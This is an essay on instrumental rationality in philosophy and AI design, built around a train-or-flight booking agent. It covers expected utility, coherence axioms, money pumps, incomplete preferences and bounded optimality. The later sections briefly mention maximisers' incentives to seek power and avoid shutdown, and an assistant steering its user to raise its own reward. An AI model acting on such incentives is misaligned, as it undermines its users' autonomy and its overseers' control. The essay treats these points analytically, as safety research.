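# Instrumental rationality in AI design and the philosophy of agency

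## Means, ends and the several senses of "rational"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. She is instrumentally rational if she then stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers, but not if she does nothing. Nearly every account of rational action includes instrumental rationality. Philosophers, economists, AI designers and social theorists all use the term, but they disagree about what makes a means suitable and whether an agent that is good only at adopting means should be called rational.

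One example shows most of the differences between the senses of "rational." A user tells a software agent, a program that can search timetables and buy tickets on its own, to get her to a meeting in Berlin by 9:00. The program can book a night train, which arrives with time to spare, or an early flight, which lets her sleep at home but leaves little margin for delay. Whichever it books, whether it acted rationally depends on which sense the speaker means.

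### Means and ends

In ordinary speech, a means is often a tool or resource, such as a ticket. Philosophers usually use the word for something the agent does, which may involve a tool. Booking the train, for example, is a means to arriving in Berlin. A means need not cause its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other relations: playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition of attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year. An action also counts as a means if it has only some chance of helping.

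A means is necessary if the agent cannot reach the end without it, and sufficient if taking it secures the end. The user needs some way of getting to Berlin, but she does not need the night train, because there is also a flight. An agent that turns down a sufficient means may simply prefer another. Effectiveness alone does not make a means suitable. Eating a sandwich would end a person's hunger pangs, and so would dying, but many philosophers deny that hunger gives anyone any reason to die. Even among harmless options, the most efficient is not always the sensible choice. Flying may be the best way from London to Paris, as Way observes, but a traveller with friends along a slower route can rationally take that route because her other ends also bear on the choice.

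"End" is ambiguous as well. It can refer to an action, such as lighting the room, or to a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The distinction between final and instrumental goals is more important. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. One can tell them apart by repeatedly asking why the agent pursues them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a chain in which someone does one thing in order to do another, and that in order to do a third, until she reaches something she does for its own sake. The booking program enters card details to buy a ticket, buys the ticket to get the user onto the train, and gets her onto the train so that she will be in Berlin by 9:00. Its instructions give no further purpose, but the user has her own reasons for the trip. She might want to be at the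 meeting to win a contract, and want the contract for some further purpose. So the same outcome can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. "Final" means only that the chain of reasons stops there, so a final goal may be trivial, wicked or short-lived.

### Belief, intention and preference

Means and ends influence an agent through its states of mind, or through whatever plays the same role in a machine. A belief represents how things are, so someone who discovers that things are otherwise has reason to give it up. Someone with an intention instead acts to make things match it. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give the example of a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. When she notices that she hasn't gone yet, she keeps the intention and goes to the shops on Wednesday. They compare intentions to an architect's blueprints and beliefs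 to sketches of an existing building.

An intention commits the person who has it in a way that even her strongest desire does not. Way imagines someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. She cannot do both, but it is not irrational to want both. If she *intends* to do both, she has made a mistake.

A preference ranks one option above another, such as the train above the flight. An agent can rank all its options before it has settled on any of them. Way sets out the traditional view, on which a person's ends are what she desires or prefers, and instrumental rationality consists in satisfying those desires or preferences as far as possible. In much recent philosophy, her ends are instead what she intends.

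The booking program has rough counterparts to all three. It stores an estimate of when the train arrives, ranks punctuality above a low fare, and at some point selects a plan and carries it out without reopening the choice. Whether these states are beliefs, preferences and intentions in the full sense is a separate question, and the distinctions are useful even while it is unanswered.

### What instrumental rationality leaves out

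Being rational about means differs from being rational about what to believe, which is a matter of following the evidence. Brunero's *Rationality and Normativity* describes a man whose view of an election result comes from wishful thinking, and another who intends to pass his final exams and believes he must study to pass, but does not intend to study. Wishful thinking is a fault in belief, which the student may not have, since he knows he has to study.

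Each kind of fault can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher John Broome's example of a guest in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames consume him. None of his beliefs is false, but he fails to take the means to his end. A driver who wants to reach Memphis has the opposite problem if he stays on Interstate 95 north because of what he takes to be conclusive evidence that it goes there. It doesn't, but his choice of means fits his end as he understands the situation. A program that reserves a seat on a discontinued train because its timetable is out of date is in the driver's position. It needs a better timetable, since a better planner would make the same booking from the old one.

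Instrumental rationality also leaves out ends-rationality, which is choosing or revising final goals in the light of reasons. Immanuel Kant made this point in the *Groundwork* (1785) when he wrote that a physician's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are of equal value as rules, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. A person can still criticize some of her goals on instrumental grounds. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain that if her desire for leisure gets in the way of a career that matters more to her, she can find fault with the desire by appealing only to her own aims. But she cannot use this method to judge whether the career itself is worth wanting.

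### Coherence and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that "What would it be rational for her to do?" can express. The first is what would make her attitudes and actions cohere with one another. The second is what she has reason to do, or ought to do. She asks herself the second question when she deliberates, and her friends try to answer it when they give her advice.

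The encyclopedia's starkest example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who intends to do so. He knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting the war, so he intends to press it. Whether he *ought* to have this intention depends on where reasons come from. Desire-based theories tie a person's reasons to satisfying his strongest present desires for things in themselves, so they imply that he ought to. Value-based theories tie reasons to what is worth achieving, regardless of what anyone wants, so they presumably imply that he ought not to. Both kinds of theory can accept that his attitudes are coherent. If he still intended to start the war and believed that this required launching a missile, but refused to intend the launch, he would be less coherent, though everyone else would be much better off.

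Ignorance can also give the two questions different answers. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic but mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic and drinking it fits everything she believes and intends, but if reasons depend on the actual circumstances, she has no reason to do it. Coherence can also be partial. Suppose a smoker wants health above all, but out of habit intends to have a cigarette and therefore intends to light up. These two intentions fit together but conflict with the smoker's wider set of desires.

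Philosophers now often use "structural rationality" to mean coherence and "substantive rationality" to mean responding correctly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out that an observer needs to know little to spot a structural fault. Suppose someone intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires sitting the entrance exam, and does not intend to sit it. An observer can tell that he is incoherent without knowing anything about his grades. To judge whether he should go to medical school, the observer would have to know his chances, the costs and whether he would enjoy being a doctor. Similarly, an engineer can check an itinerary for missing steps without an opinion about the trip.

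Some philosophers, including Broome, reserve the word "rational" for coherence. They point to cases like that of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her carries salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but eating it would not be irrational. Defenders of the wider usage answer that rationality requires people to respond to a reason only if their evidence makes it available, and Lois has no evidence of salmonella. Those who study belief mostly favour the wider usage, and call a belief irrational if it goes against the evidence, even when it conflicts with nothing else the believer thinks.

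A more radical proposal denies that coherence is a separate standard. Its supporters say an incoherent set of attitudes is simply one that guarantees some failure to respond to reasons. Brunero tests this with a case in which he intends to improve his department's webpage, which is a kindness and not a duty. He believes, on good evidence, that he must contact technical support immediately to do so, but he does not intend to contact them. The goal is permissible, the belief is sound, and nothing obliges him to get in touch, so each item is acceptable by itself, yet the combination still looks defective. One reply is that keeping an intention one will not carry out tends to waste time and attention, which gives one a reason to drop it. That may be true, but the defect is plain before anyone has worked out what was wasted, which is some reason to keep the question of coherence separate from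 the question of what reasons he has.

### Ancestry

The idea has a long history, and its earlier versions differ considerably. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. But he did not think that reaching one's goal was enough for deliberating well, since a clever bad man may calculate correctly and bring a great evil on himself. Many scholars doubt that Aristotle meant to exclude ends. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that he did, but that he saw deliberation as only one part of reasoning, so ends could lie outside deliberation and still within reason. David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40, called reason the "slave of the passions" and saw nothing contrary to reason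 in preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On his account, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or about what will achieve the end, and even then, strictly speaking, it is the belief that is unreasonable. Philosophers therefore call the view that all practical rationality is instrumental "Humean", although many now read Hume as doubting that actions can be contrary to reason in any sense, which would rule out instrumental irrationality too. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which prescribe an action as a means to something one wills, from the categorical imperative, which prescribes an action without reference to any further end. In the twentieth century, economists and decision theorists expressed the instrumental idea mathematically. In their theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility, a probability-weighted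 measure of how far outcomes satisfy its preferences.

### Three verdicts on one booking

Suppose the program books the early flight, fog closes the airport, and the user misses her meeting. Someone may still say that the program acted rationally, meaning that the flight was the best bet given the information the program had about delays and how much the user dislikes sleeping on trains. That claim can be true even though she missed the meeting.

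Another person may mean that the plan was consistent. The program had the goal of a 9:00 arrival, calculated that the user had to be at the airport by 5:30, and ordered a taxi to match. If it had ordered the taxi for 6:00 without changing that estimate, the plan would have been inconsistent, even if the flight was a good bet. A consistent plan can also be a poor bet, if its steps all lead to a flight that usually runs late.

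Or the speaker may be judging the trip itself. If a ten-minute call would have done as well, or if the purpose of the meeting is to defraud a pension fund, one may deny that it was rational to book anything, however good the odds or neat the itinerary. A program whose task begins with "get her to Berlin" can do well on both of the other counts without ever assessing whether she should go.

Decision theorists and many AI designers hold that an agent is instrumentally rational when it chooses the action with the best expected outcome, given its own preferences and beliefs. Many philosophers of action hold that instrumental rationality consists in having intentions that fit together, so an agent fails at it by intending an end but not the means it believes necessary. Other philosophers argue that a rational agent must be able to judge its ends as well as choose effective means. Social theorists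 who write about "instrumental reason" are criticising a way of thinking that they see as common in modern institutions, in which people look only for efficient means and don't examine the ends.

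## Instrumental rationality as choosing the best expected outcome

Most AI designers share the decision theorists' view that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, has described much of the field as working out how to build machines that are rational in this sense, an approach he calls the "standard model." Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his summary that people build optimising machines, feed objectives into them, "and off they go."

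Many definitions of intelligence rest on the same idea. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than 70 definitions to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A program that plays superb chess but does nothing else would rate poorly by this definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which allows him to hold that a very intelligent agent might have almost any final goal. *Agent* (2022), an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby, defines a rational agent as one that has a utility function and takes the action that maximises it. It also gives Russell and Norvig's much broader definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This broader definition includes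 a thermostat, which doesn't weigh consequences.

Early AI research used a simpler rule. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace it to John McCarthy and Allen Newell: an agent should take any action that it believes will certainly achieve one of its goals. This rule gives no advice about the trip to Berlin, because a strike could stop the night train and fog could delay the flight. Nor can it choose between two certain routes when one costs twice as much as the other. Expected utility handles both cases:

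$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here P(o | a) is the agent's own estimate of the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

### The Berlin booking in numbers

Suppose that arriving by 9:00 is worth 1000 to the user and arriving late is worth nothing. The train costs 120 on the same scale and gets her there on time unless there is a strike, which has a 10% chance. The flight costs 200 and is on time 97% of the time. Neither ticket is refundable. The train scores 0.9 × 1000 − 120 = 780, and the flight scores 0.97 × 1000 − 200 = 770. The program should book the train, which scores higher by only 10.

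If punctuality is worth 2000 to her, the train scores 1680 and the flight 1740, so the program should book the flight. The two options tie at a value of about 1143, where the flight's extra seven percentage points of reliability are worth the extra 80 it costs. Below that value, the program should book the train. The theory doesn't determine whether punctuality should be worth 1000 or 2000 to her, so a program that repeatedly books expensive flights for a user who overrates all her meetings is still acting rationally.

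The utilities affect the program's choices only through the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the designer multiplied every utility by ten, or added 500 to each, the program would make the same bookings.

### The four axioms

Instead of averaging, a cautious program might always buy the most reliable ticket, whatever it costs. The main argument for averaging comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability, so both tickets to Berlin are lotteries.

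*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble between X and a third lottery to a gamble between Y and that lottery at the same odds. Continuity requires that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a certain Y when X is likely enough, and prefers the certain Y when Z is likely enough.

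Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To construct such a function, one can assign a utility of 1000 to arriving at 9:00 and 0 to missing the meeting. If the user is indifferent between arriving at 9:30 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of arriving at 9:00 and a 40% chance of missing the meeting, then arriving at 9:30 has a utility of 600. Continuity guarantees that some such gamble exists. Independence allows one to replace the 9:30 arrival with that gamble in any larger lottery. Repeating this reduces any itinerary to a single chance of the best outcome, and the user prefers the itinerary with the highest chance.

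So the utilities summarise preferences that the agent already has. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent performs any calculation or that it ought to satisfy the axioms, and many people don't satisfy them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference implies that $1 million has more than half the utility of $3 million, and her second implies that it has less than half, so no utility function fits both. The two preferences violate independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed in.

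Continuity can also look too strong. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Completeness has the most critics, including the game theorist Robert Aumann. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes his remark that it is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and uses a family of utility functions instead of a single one to represent an agent that can't rank every pair of options. One objection is that nobody has opinions about every possible pair of lotteries. Gustafsson replies that the axiom doesn't require this. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a method for working out any sum when asked. The harder cases are those in which a person compares two options and still can't rank them.

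### The cost of thinking

Now suppose the program can find out before booking whether there will be a strike. If there is no strike, which has a 90% chance, it books the train and scores 880. If there is one, it books the flight and scores 770. Its expected score is 0.9 × 880 + 0.1 × 770 = 869, which is 89 more than if it books the train without checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the fees or lost time lower the score by less than 89. If they would lower it by 100, the program should book the train without checking, even though it would buy a useless ticket one time in ten.

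Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived. Such agents don't exist outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. Under a weaker standard, an agent only has to eventually produce the answer that was right when it began. A chess program could meet this standard even if it took 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose the right move. An agent could instead work out in advance which calculations are worth doing, but this also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

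The economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time "satisfice": they search only until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. If the program's aspiration level is 750 and it looks at the flight first, it finds a score of 770, books the flight and never evaluates the train. It loses 10 points but avoids the rest of the search. Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes much real behaviour, but they say Simon's work didn't lead to a general theory of how to design agents with limited resources. For some problems one can calculate the best aspiration level, but doing so leaves the rest of the agent's design unchanged.

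Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies the standard to the whole program:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{\,l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is a particular machine, and 𝓛<sub>M</sub> is the set of all programs that can run on it. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in 𝓛<sub>M</sub> has a higher V. Because this definition compares only programs that M can run, at least one program always meets it.

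Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best in some simple settings. When each unit of time lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program runs the single procedure whose quality, minus the deduction for its running time, is highest. Suppose every minute of delay takes 10 points off the traveller's score. Booking the train at once scores 780. Checking for a strike first scores 819 if the check takes five minutes but only 769 if it takes ten, so the program should skip the slower check and book. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time.

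When a deadline is uncertain, it is useful to have a rough answer ready. In one of their examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. A program runs three procedures in turn, which take two, five and seven seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between the first and second answers, and a 30% chance that it falls after the second. The third procedure never finishes in time, so the program's expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

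A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to calculate expected utilities. For this traveller, the rule "check for strikes, then book the train if it is running" might be the best program available, though it contains no numbers. But how good the rule is depends on the environments its designer chose it for. If the airline's delays doubled, the rule would still send her to the airport whenever there was a strike.

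The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people under the name "resource rationality." They ask which ways of thinking make the best use of a mind's limited time and computing power, and on this approach some apparent biases turn out to be reasonable shortcuts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends the approach for analysing AI systems and cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a function has to approximate, and it may do better by its own standards if it doesn't try to be perfectly consistent.

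### Money pumps

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson opens with a story set in 1955, in which a dean offers a candidate three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title makes up for the slightly lower pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Starting with A, she pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

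A candidate who knows which offers are coming can avoid this. She foresees that if she accepted B, she would then pay to get back to A. That would leave her with A minus the bribe, which she likes less than C, so she stops at C. Gustafsson changes the offers so that foresight doesn't protect her. In a version with the same contracts, the dean tells her in advance that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one. First, she can pay $20 to keep A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses again, to swap A for C.

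She reasons backwards. If it came to the last offer, she would take C, since she prefers it to A. So the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

A similar scheme works against the gambler who violates independence. Suppose she has a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, so her overall chance of winning the $3 million is one in three. If she reaches the toss, someone will offer her $1 million instead, and she knows she will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. So she pays a small fee in advance for a ticket that comes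 without the offer, even though she could have turned the offer down for free.

These arguments rest on disputable assumptions. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should guide a choice, so offers that the agent has already refused are irrelevant. He also assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in *any* possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter to him whether such deans exist. For continuity, he finds only what he calls "almost" a money pump, in which an agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in its chances, but its loss isn't certain.

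### Incomplete preferences

The most important dispute is about completeness, because Gustafsson relies on it when he argues for the versions of the other axioms that the theorem needs. In Thornley's example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But if she can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, she may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, and having to choose one of the items doesn't show that she has no gap, because she may be choosing arbitrarily.

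Suppose she owns the egg. Someone offers her the album for it, and then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and end up with the egg and one dollar less, but she doesn't have to. Gustafsson therefore builds a longer series of offers that forces her into such a loss if she follows a precautionary rule: never take a path that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better.

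In his series she starts with the egg, and the offers end when she accepts one. The offers are, in order, to keep the egg for $1, to keep it for $2, to swap it for the album, and to swap it for the album minus $1. She might accept or refuse the last offer. Refusing the album could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept the album. That makes the $2 offer a choice between the album and the egg minus $2, and again she might choose either. Refusing to pay $1 could then cost her $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she pays $1 to keep an egg she already owned.

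Thornley replies that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. For example, she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or accept the album minus a dollar after refusing the album. Refusing the opening offer then no longer exposes her to a loss, so she has no reason to pay.

He also shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive and she can foresee the choices she will face. Suppose she gives up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. She must then take C, which would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

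Gustafsson considers policies of this kind and denies that rationality can require them. Once she has refused the album, her refusal is a sunk cost, and if she has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, it is hard to see why taking either would be irrational. He may be right, but he is asking which preferences are rational, while Thornley is asking which preferences advanced AI systems will have. Anyone who claims that money pumps will push these systems towards complete preferences has to show that the systems won't follow such a policy. Thornley only needs the policy to be available to them and to have no downside for them.

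An agent that refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album has not necessarily come to prefer the album. The refusal depends on the agent's history, and an agent that had never been offered the egg might still take either the album or the egg minus a dollar. One could recover a complete ranking by including the history in the description of each outcome, but with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

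Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems," which supposedly prove that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk pursuing a strategy that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Thornley examines the theorems they cite and finds that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. The "Dutch book" results concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

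Defenders have a better argument than the theorems. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and a co-author, starts with an agent that won't trade a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, or the reverse. Wentworth argues that this agent could do better, even by its original preferences, by committing to a more complete ranking, though he once thought such an agent was safe from loss. If so, capable agents would tend to fill in the gaps in their preferences. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way of choosing, in which the agent doesn't look ahead and rejects any trade that lowers its score on even one of its utility functions.

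Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that has the agent look ahead, and aims to show that an agent can follow it without accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari that the chooser can't compare. A commenter on Petersen's paper objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants the agent's preferences to stay incomplete, though before picking a plan the agent had no preference about which one it picked and would not have paid to be steered towards either.

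There is also a practical reason to doubt that AI systems will end up satisfying the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by Bales that acting as an expected-utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the relevant goods. People more often take advantage of one another through lies, threats or better information, which also work on an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet many companies with such boards survive in competitive markets.

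These replies are compatible with a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the pressure to avoid such losses pushes AI systems toward goal-directed behavior, even if it doesn't make them fully goal-directed. If an inconsistency regularly causes a system losses, its designers have a reason to remove it. This is a reason to expect rough consistency in the situations a system often encounters, which is much weaker than having a single utility function that covers everything.

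### Where the goal sits in a machine

In the standard model, someone outside the agent supplies the objective. Russell and Subramanian likewise treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent may or may not contain a copy of it, depending on how the agent works.

A planner receives a description of the goal and a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. Because the goal is explicit, anyone planning a trip can read "in Berlin by 9:00," change it to "in Hamburg by noon," and get a different itinerary from the same program.

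In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which might give 1000 for each punctual arrival and subtract the fare. Training over many simulated trips adjusts a policy, the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation, to increase its average total reward. The finished policy can run without the reward function and may contain nothing that corresponds to it. If the cheapest train was always punctual during training, the policy may have learned only to buy the cheapest ticket, and it will keep doing so when the cheap trains start running late. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, typically describe it as a mismatch between the learned utility function and the intended one. That description assumes the policy has a utility function, but a habit of buying the cheapest ticket need not involve one.

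A prompted language model's goal is spread over several places. The model first learns to predict human text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. The user states their goal later, in the prompt. "Get me to Berlin by 9:00" doesn't specify how bad it would be to arrive at 9:10, or how much the user would pay to avoid it, so the model has to infer this from context. Researchers can also fit a utility function to a model's choices, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does, but the function describes the pattern in those choices and doesn't locate a goal inside the model.

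The training method also builds in a view of the people who supply the comparisons. A common assumption is that someone chooses option c with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With β at 0.1 and the scores from the booking example, she would choose the train over the flight about 73% of the time. A system can also use the formula in reverse to estimate her utilities from her choices.

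But the comparisons usually give her no way to say that she can't compare the two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational person who has to choose anyway can then appear to be making mistakes. The system treats her preferential gap as noise around a ranking she doesn't have.

### Preference maximisation as a design standard

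Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for approaches that represent human values as preferences, treat rationality as maximising the satisfaction of those preferences, and try to align AI systems with them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this as the dominant technical paradigm in alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject it as a general design standard. If rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and competition doesn't force AI systems to have them, designers can build systems without them.

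They give two reasons for doing so. One is faithfulness to the user, since someone who can't rank two careers may not want an assistant that assigns a number to each and nudges her towards the higher one. The other is safety, because for many utility functions a sufficiently capable maximiser would have an incentive to gain power and avoid shutdown.

They would prefer systems that work like tools, optimising within one task and indifferent to everything outside it. A route planner is like this already: it finds a route and stops. General-purpose assistants are harder, because they work across many tasks and can represent both themselves and their users. One tempting solution is to give the assistant a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state of the world s and the current context c, such as the user's latest request. But an assistant that cares about its total reward over time maximises

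$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

where ξ is the whole history of states and contexts. If booking trips usually earns it 900 and editing essays earns it 300, it can raise the total by persuading the user to travel more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that ranks its options completely within any fixed sequence of contexts but has no preference between different sequences. It would do its best on the essay and have no reason to steer the user away from it. This proposal depends on the gaps staying open. If Wentworth is right that capable agents tend to close them, the incentive to steer could return.

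The best reply to their case starts from their own concessions. They accept that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people usually know how to trade time against comfort. They also admit that it is unclear how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale, and that an expected-utility maximiser might be safe if it were uncertain about which utility function to maximise.

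The booking program shows how this uncertainty could help. Suppose it assigns equal probability to punctuality being worth 1000 or 2000 to the user. Booking the flight without asking has an expected score of 1255, and booking the train scores 1230. If the program asks her first, it can book the train in one case and the flight in the other, for an expected score of 1260. Asking is therefore worth up to 5 points. So a maximiser can have a reason to consult its user, and the reason is stronger when more depends on her answer.

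This reply seems sufficient for a train ticket, but it is weaker for an assistant helping someone decide whether to take a job in Berlin and leave her family behind. The calculation assumes that the program is uncertain because it doesn't know a number that the user could supply. If she has thought it over and still can't compare the two lives, there may be no such number.

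## Instrumental rationality as consistency between intentions

Someone who can't rank a job in Berlin against a life at home can still decide to take the job. If she then does nothing to find a flat there, even though she knows she needs one, she is making a mistake, and an observer can see this without assigning a value to either life. Many philosophers of action treat this as the basic kind of instrumental irrationality and call the standard she violates means-end coherence.

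### The requirement, stated exactly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a careful version. Let E be an end and M a means. An agent is incoherent at a given moment if all of the following hold at that moment:

- It intends to E.
- It believes that it will E only if it now intends to M.
- It does not intend to M.

Looser wordings of the requirement would count people as irrational when they have done nothing wrong. Wanting an end doesn't commit anyone to the means, and someone who refuses one sufficient means may be planning to use another. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she needn't intend the pain she knows she will cause, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. Because of the word "now", a new doctoral student doesn't violate the requirement if she has no intention yet of submitting her final paperwork and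 trusts herself to form one in a few years.

Joseph Raz's *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005) gives further cases in which an agent has an end but no intention about the means, and is still fully rational. In one, Raz plans to visit a friend in Covent Garden in two hours and hasn't chosen between the bus, a taxi and the underground. In another, a smoker has resolved to quit and believes that stopping outright is the only way, but is still working up the nerve. The exact definition can accommodate both cases. The smoker is incoherent only if he believes that he will fail unless he forms the intention at once. Few smokers believe that, so true incoherence is rarer than it seems.

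The booking program can still become incoherent. Suppose the flight has sold out and sales for the night train close in a few seconds. The program intends to get its user to Berlin by 9:00 and believes that it will succeed only if it now intends to book the train, but it has no such intention. It can restore coherence by forming the intention and booking, by dropping the trip and warning the user that she will miss her meeting, or by revising the belief, perhaps because it finds an overnight coach. Revising the belief is reasonable only if the program has evidence for another route. Deleting the belief just because it hadn't booked the train would restore coherence through wishful thinking.

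The requirement comes from Kant's hypothetical imperative. An example is "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test", which no longer applies to someone who gives up on law school. Kant thought such imperatives needed little explanation because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. He called the connection analytic, meaning that it follows from what willing an end is. Without the qualification about reason, this would make incoherence impossible, since a person who didn't will the means would not really will the end. Yet Kant also held that imperatives apply to a will that can disobey them. A more natural reading is that reason *requires* anyone who wills the end to will the means. Christine Korsgaard, who pointed out that Kant should have written "means believed necessary", goes further and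 argues that willing an end is itself a commitment to taking the means.

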